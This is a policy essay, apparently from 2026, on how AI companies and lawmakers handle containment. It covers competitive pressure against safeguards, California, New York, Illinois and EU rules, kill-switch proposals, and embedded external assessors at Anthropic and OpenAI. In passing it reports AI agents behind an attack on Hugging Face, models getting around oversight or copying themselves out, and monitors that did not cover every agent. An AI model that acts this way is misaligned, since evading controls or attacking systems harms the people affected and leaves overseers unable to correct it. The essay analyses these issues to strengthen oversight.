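Restrictions slow companies down and cost them money, as those that tightened them in 2026 found. At the end of August OpenAI was still holding back a large training run, and Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training to improve safety. If time horizons double every four months, a company that loses one month will have a horizon about 16% shorter than an otherwise equal rival's. Most companies could withstand one such delay, but a company that is delayed a month by every new safeguard will fall well behind.

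Narrow access also inconveniences the staff who have to work with it. David Rein, the METR researcher who played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, found overly broad permissions among the weaknesses there, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Whoever granted them may have wanted to save time, though the finding doesn't establish the reason. The pressure to loosen restrictions is clearer in the exceptions to network limits that OpenAI makes for its own engineers and Anthropic offers to Claude Code's users.

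A company may also fear that its rivals will skip the safeguards it pays for. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development in September, and that several industry leaders endorsed the call. One reason to ask everyone to slow down is that a company loses ground by slowing down alone. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy" and wants to speed up development because of competition from China. These statements show that the people in charge feel competitive pressure, but not that any company dropped a particular restriction because a rival had done so.

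### What the law requires

Most of the new rules require companies to disclose their safeguards but let them choose which ones to use. The New York terms below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois terms come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | When it applies | Main duties | Containment or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
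| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Disclosure, plus a duty to keep one's own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Mainly disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and outside audit |
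| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The underlying legal duties began in August 2025, and the EU could enforce them from August 2026 | Assess the largest risks, reduce them to an acceptable level and report to the regulator | Some containment, for companies that sign |

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

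The company decides what to promise in its framework, and it can choose to promise little. But it has to follow what it publishes, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to loosen a restriction quietly, as long as the restriction was already in the framework.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Under California's law as passed in 2025, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could probably have argued that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable on either ground.

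The EU code comes closest to requiring containment. The EU's AI Act obliges makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks, and a company can sign the voluntary code to show that it complies. The code's safety and security chapter treats a model as a possible insider threat that might sabotage the company or copy itself out of the company's systems, and it lists sandboxes among the expected safeguards. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the regulator another way.

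Some evidence suggests that these rules change what companies write down. The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows that the company added loss of control to its list of tracked risks in February 2026, after the EU, New York and California had settled their rules. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether Microsoft's engineers now work differently.

None of these rules covers a hospital that merely uses an AI coder. The hospital may face penalties under privacy law if patient records leak, but its own managers have to make sure that the temporary database access actually ends.

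### Rules for stopping a model

Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. It rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and a model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release. A model rates high for autonomy if it can do several days' worth of general human work alone, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. The best AI coders must be near that threshold, since METR had already credited Claude Mythos Preview with software tasks that take a person two working days.

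But Microsoft has set no such levels for loss of control. The company is still researching how to test for this risk and how much of it to accept, so its promise to pause has no defined trigger for the danger that containment mainly addresses. Microsoft's executives or their delegates also make the final decision to release a model. The company has internal audit and board oversight, but everyone involved in the decision works for or governs the company that would bear the cost of a pause.

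According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct requires its own models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is a form of alignment because it relies on the model to follow the rules. A misaligned model might ignore them, which is why Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

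California may eventually require something of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers include a "kill switch", a way to shut off a model in an emergency. After the break-ins of 2026 he changed his mind, and on 18 September he ordered two state agencies to recommend how the law could require one. Kuang reports that he also asked for recommendations on:

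- requiring outside evaluation of AI companies;
- having someone independent verify the safety frameworks that companies already publish;
- widening the incidents they must report to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

The agencies had until 16 November to make their recommendations, early enough for a special session of the legislature to consider them. The order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Newsom also appointed four outside experts as advisers. One of them, Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, said the hard questions were who verifies a company's safety claims and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

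A kill switch would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI could already stop its tests but the people on call had advised against it. A switch also has to reach every copy of the model, including any rogue deployment. A legal requirement might still be useful if it forced companies to decide in advance who may stop a model and on what evidence, and to practise stopping it.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

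Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and would not show whether a company's monitors cover all of its agents. Apollo does external testing itself and would gain from more demand for it, but the argument fits the facts. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that most of the agents ran on, so no pre-release test would have taken place.

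In September several AI companies promised to let outsiders work inside them. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has also brought in other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

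OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a separate job.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Its own reports, which Anthropic can't veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
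| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine alignment or control in training, tests or internal use; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a later test of its monitors | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
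| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's arrangement is broader than OpenAI's. METR can look into incidents and working practices at Anthropic wherever they lead, while each assessor at OpenAI examines an agreed area and needs permission to go further. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman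 had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme was much more restrictive than promised. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

The most serious restriction is probably that Transluce can't publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If a model like the one behind the July attack did badly, Transluce could tell the company and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public. The terms do offer some protection, since Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

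Apollo can publish something an employee told it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to discuss Apollo's working conditions an essential part of the agreement. That right at least lets readers judge how much the restrictions matter.

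According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is normal and sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding such as "the monitors did not run on these tests", where the public mainly needs to know how long the problem lasted.

### What the public doesn't get to see

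METR's terms at Anthropic have improved. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto their review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. Now Anthropic can require redactions only for things like customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

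Even so, redactions can remove most of what a reader would need, as they did in the November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

A committee of the British parliament then asked for the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping this information from competitors, and arguably a safety reason too, since publishing it could speed up the AI race. But the letter offers the committee no confidential way to check the evidence.

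METR acknowledged the limits of its earlier pilot, which produced the Frontier Risk Report. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But a company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its own non-public information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to leave.

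METR disclosed other compromises too:

- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR noted this only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions.
- Companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capability.
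- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR says it made some of these choices, including the silent exit, partly to keep good working relationships. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the list suggests they are wrong. But the list shows that voluntary access is a weak foundation, because an assessor that offends a company may lose access, while the company can look for a friendlier assessor or do without one.

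### The case for making checks mandatory

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. But a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its examiner or send one away. Mandatory checks would give AI assessors some of the same protection from being replaced or dismissed. The checks would also reduce companies' fear of losing ground to a careless rival, since the rival would face them too. Amodei has since published five principles for AI safety laws, including a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve itself.

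Cost is the weakest objection for large developers. Apollo's team of six worked for four months, which equals two years of one person's work. Even at $500,000 a year per person, that is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just reaches California's threshold. A law that made companies wait for an assessor's approval before training or using a model would cost them far more through delay. Requiring companies to admit assessors and answer their questions need not cause much delay. Smaller developers would feel the expense more, which is a good reason to keep a revenue threshold.

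The need for secrecy is a better objection, because assessors learn things competitors would value and some of their findings could help attackers. But a law could require a company to give the full report to a regulator bound by confidentiality, and a shorter version to the public. OpenAI already does something similar by sending Transluce's unredacted report to its foundation's committee, though that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. A regulator could also leak or lose the report, so this would reduce the problem without removing it.

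The objection that rules become outdated is harder to answer. A law that required a particular sandbox or monitor could soon require the wrong thing, especially if monitors can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning. Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" while companies' claims about risk are still so vague. An auditor who approved a vague claim could make a company look safer than it is. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which assessors then try to confirm or disprove. It also warns that the assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

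Requirements should last longer if an assessor can check them without settling whether the model has good intentions. For example, a company could state that its monitors run on every internal agent, that it checks network isolation before each risky test, and that staff can stop a run within a set time. OpenAI's monitoring would have failed the first of these checks in July. The case for mandatory access, logs and incident reports is therefore much stronger than the case for a legal list of approved containment methods or an official rating that a model is safe.

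Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. If the length of the tasks AI coders can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will be at least nine times what it is now by then.
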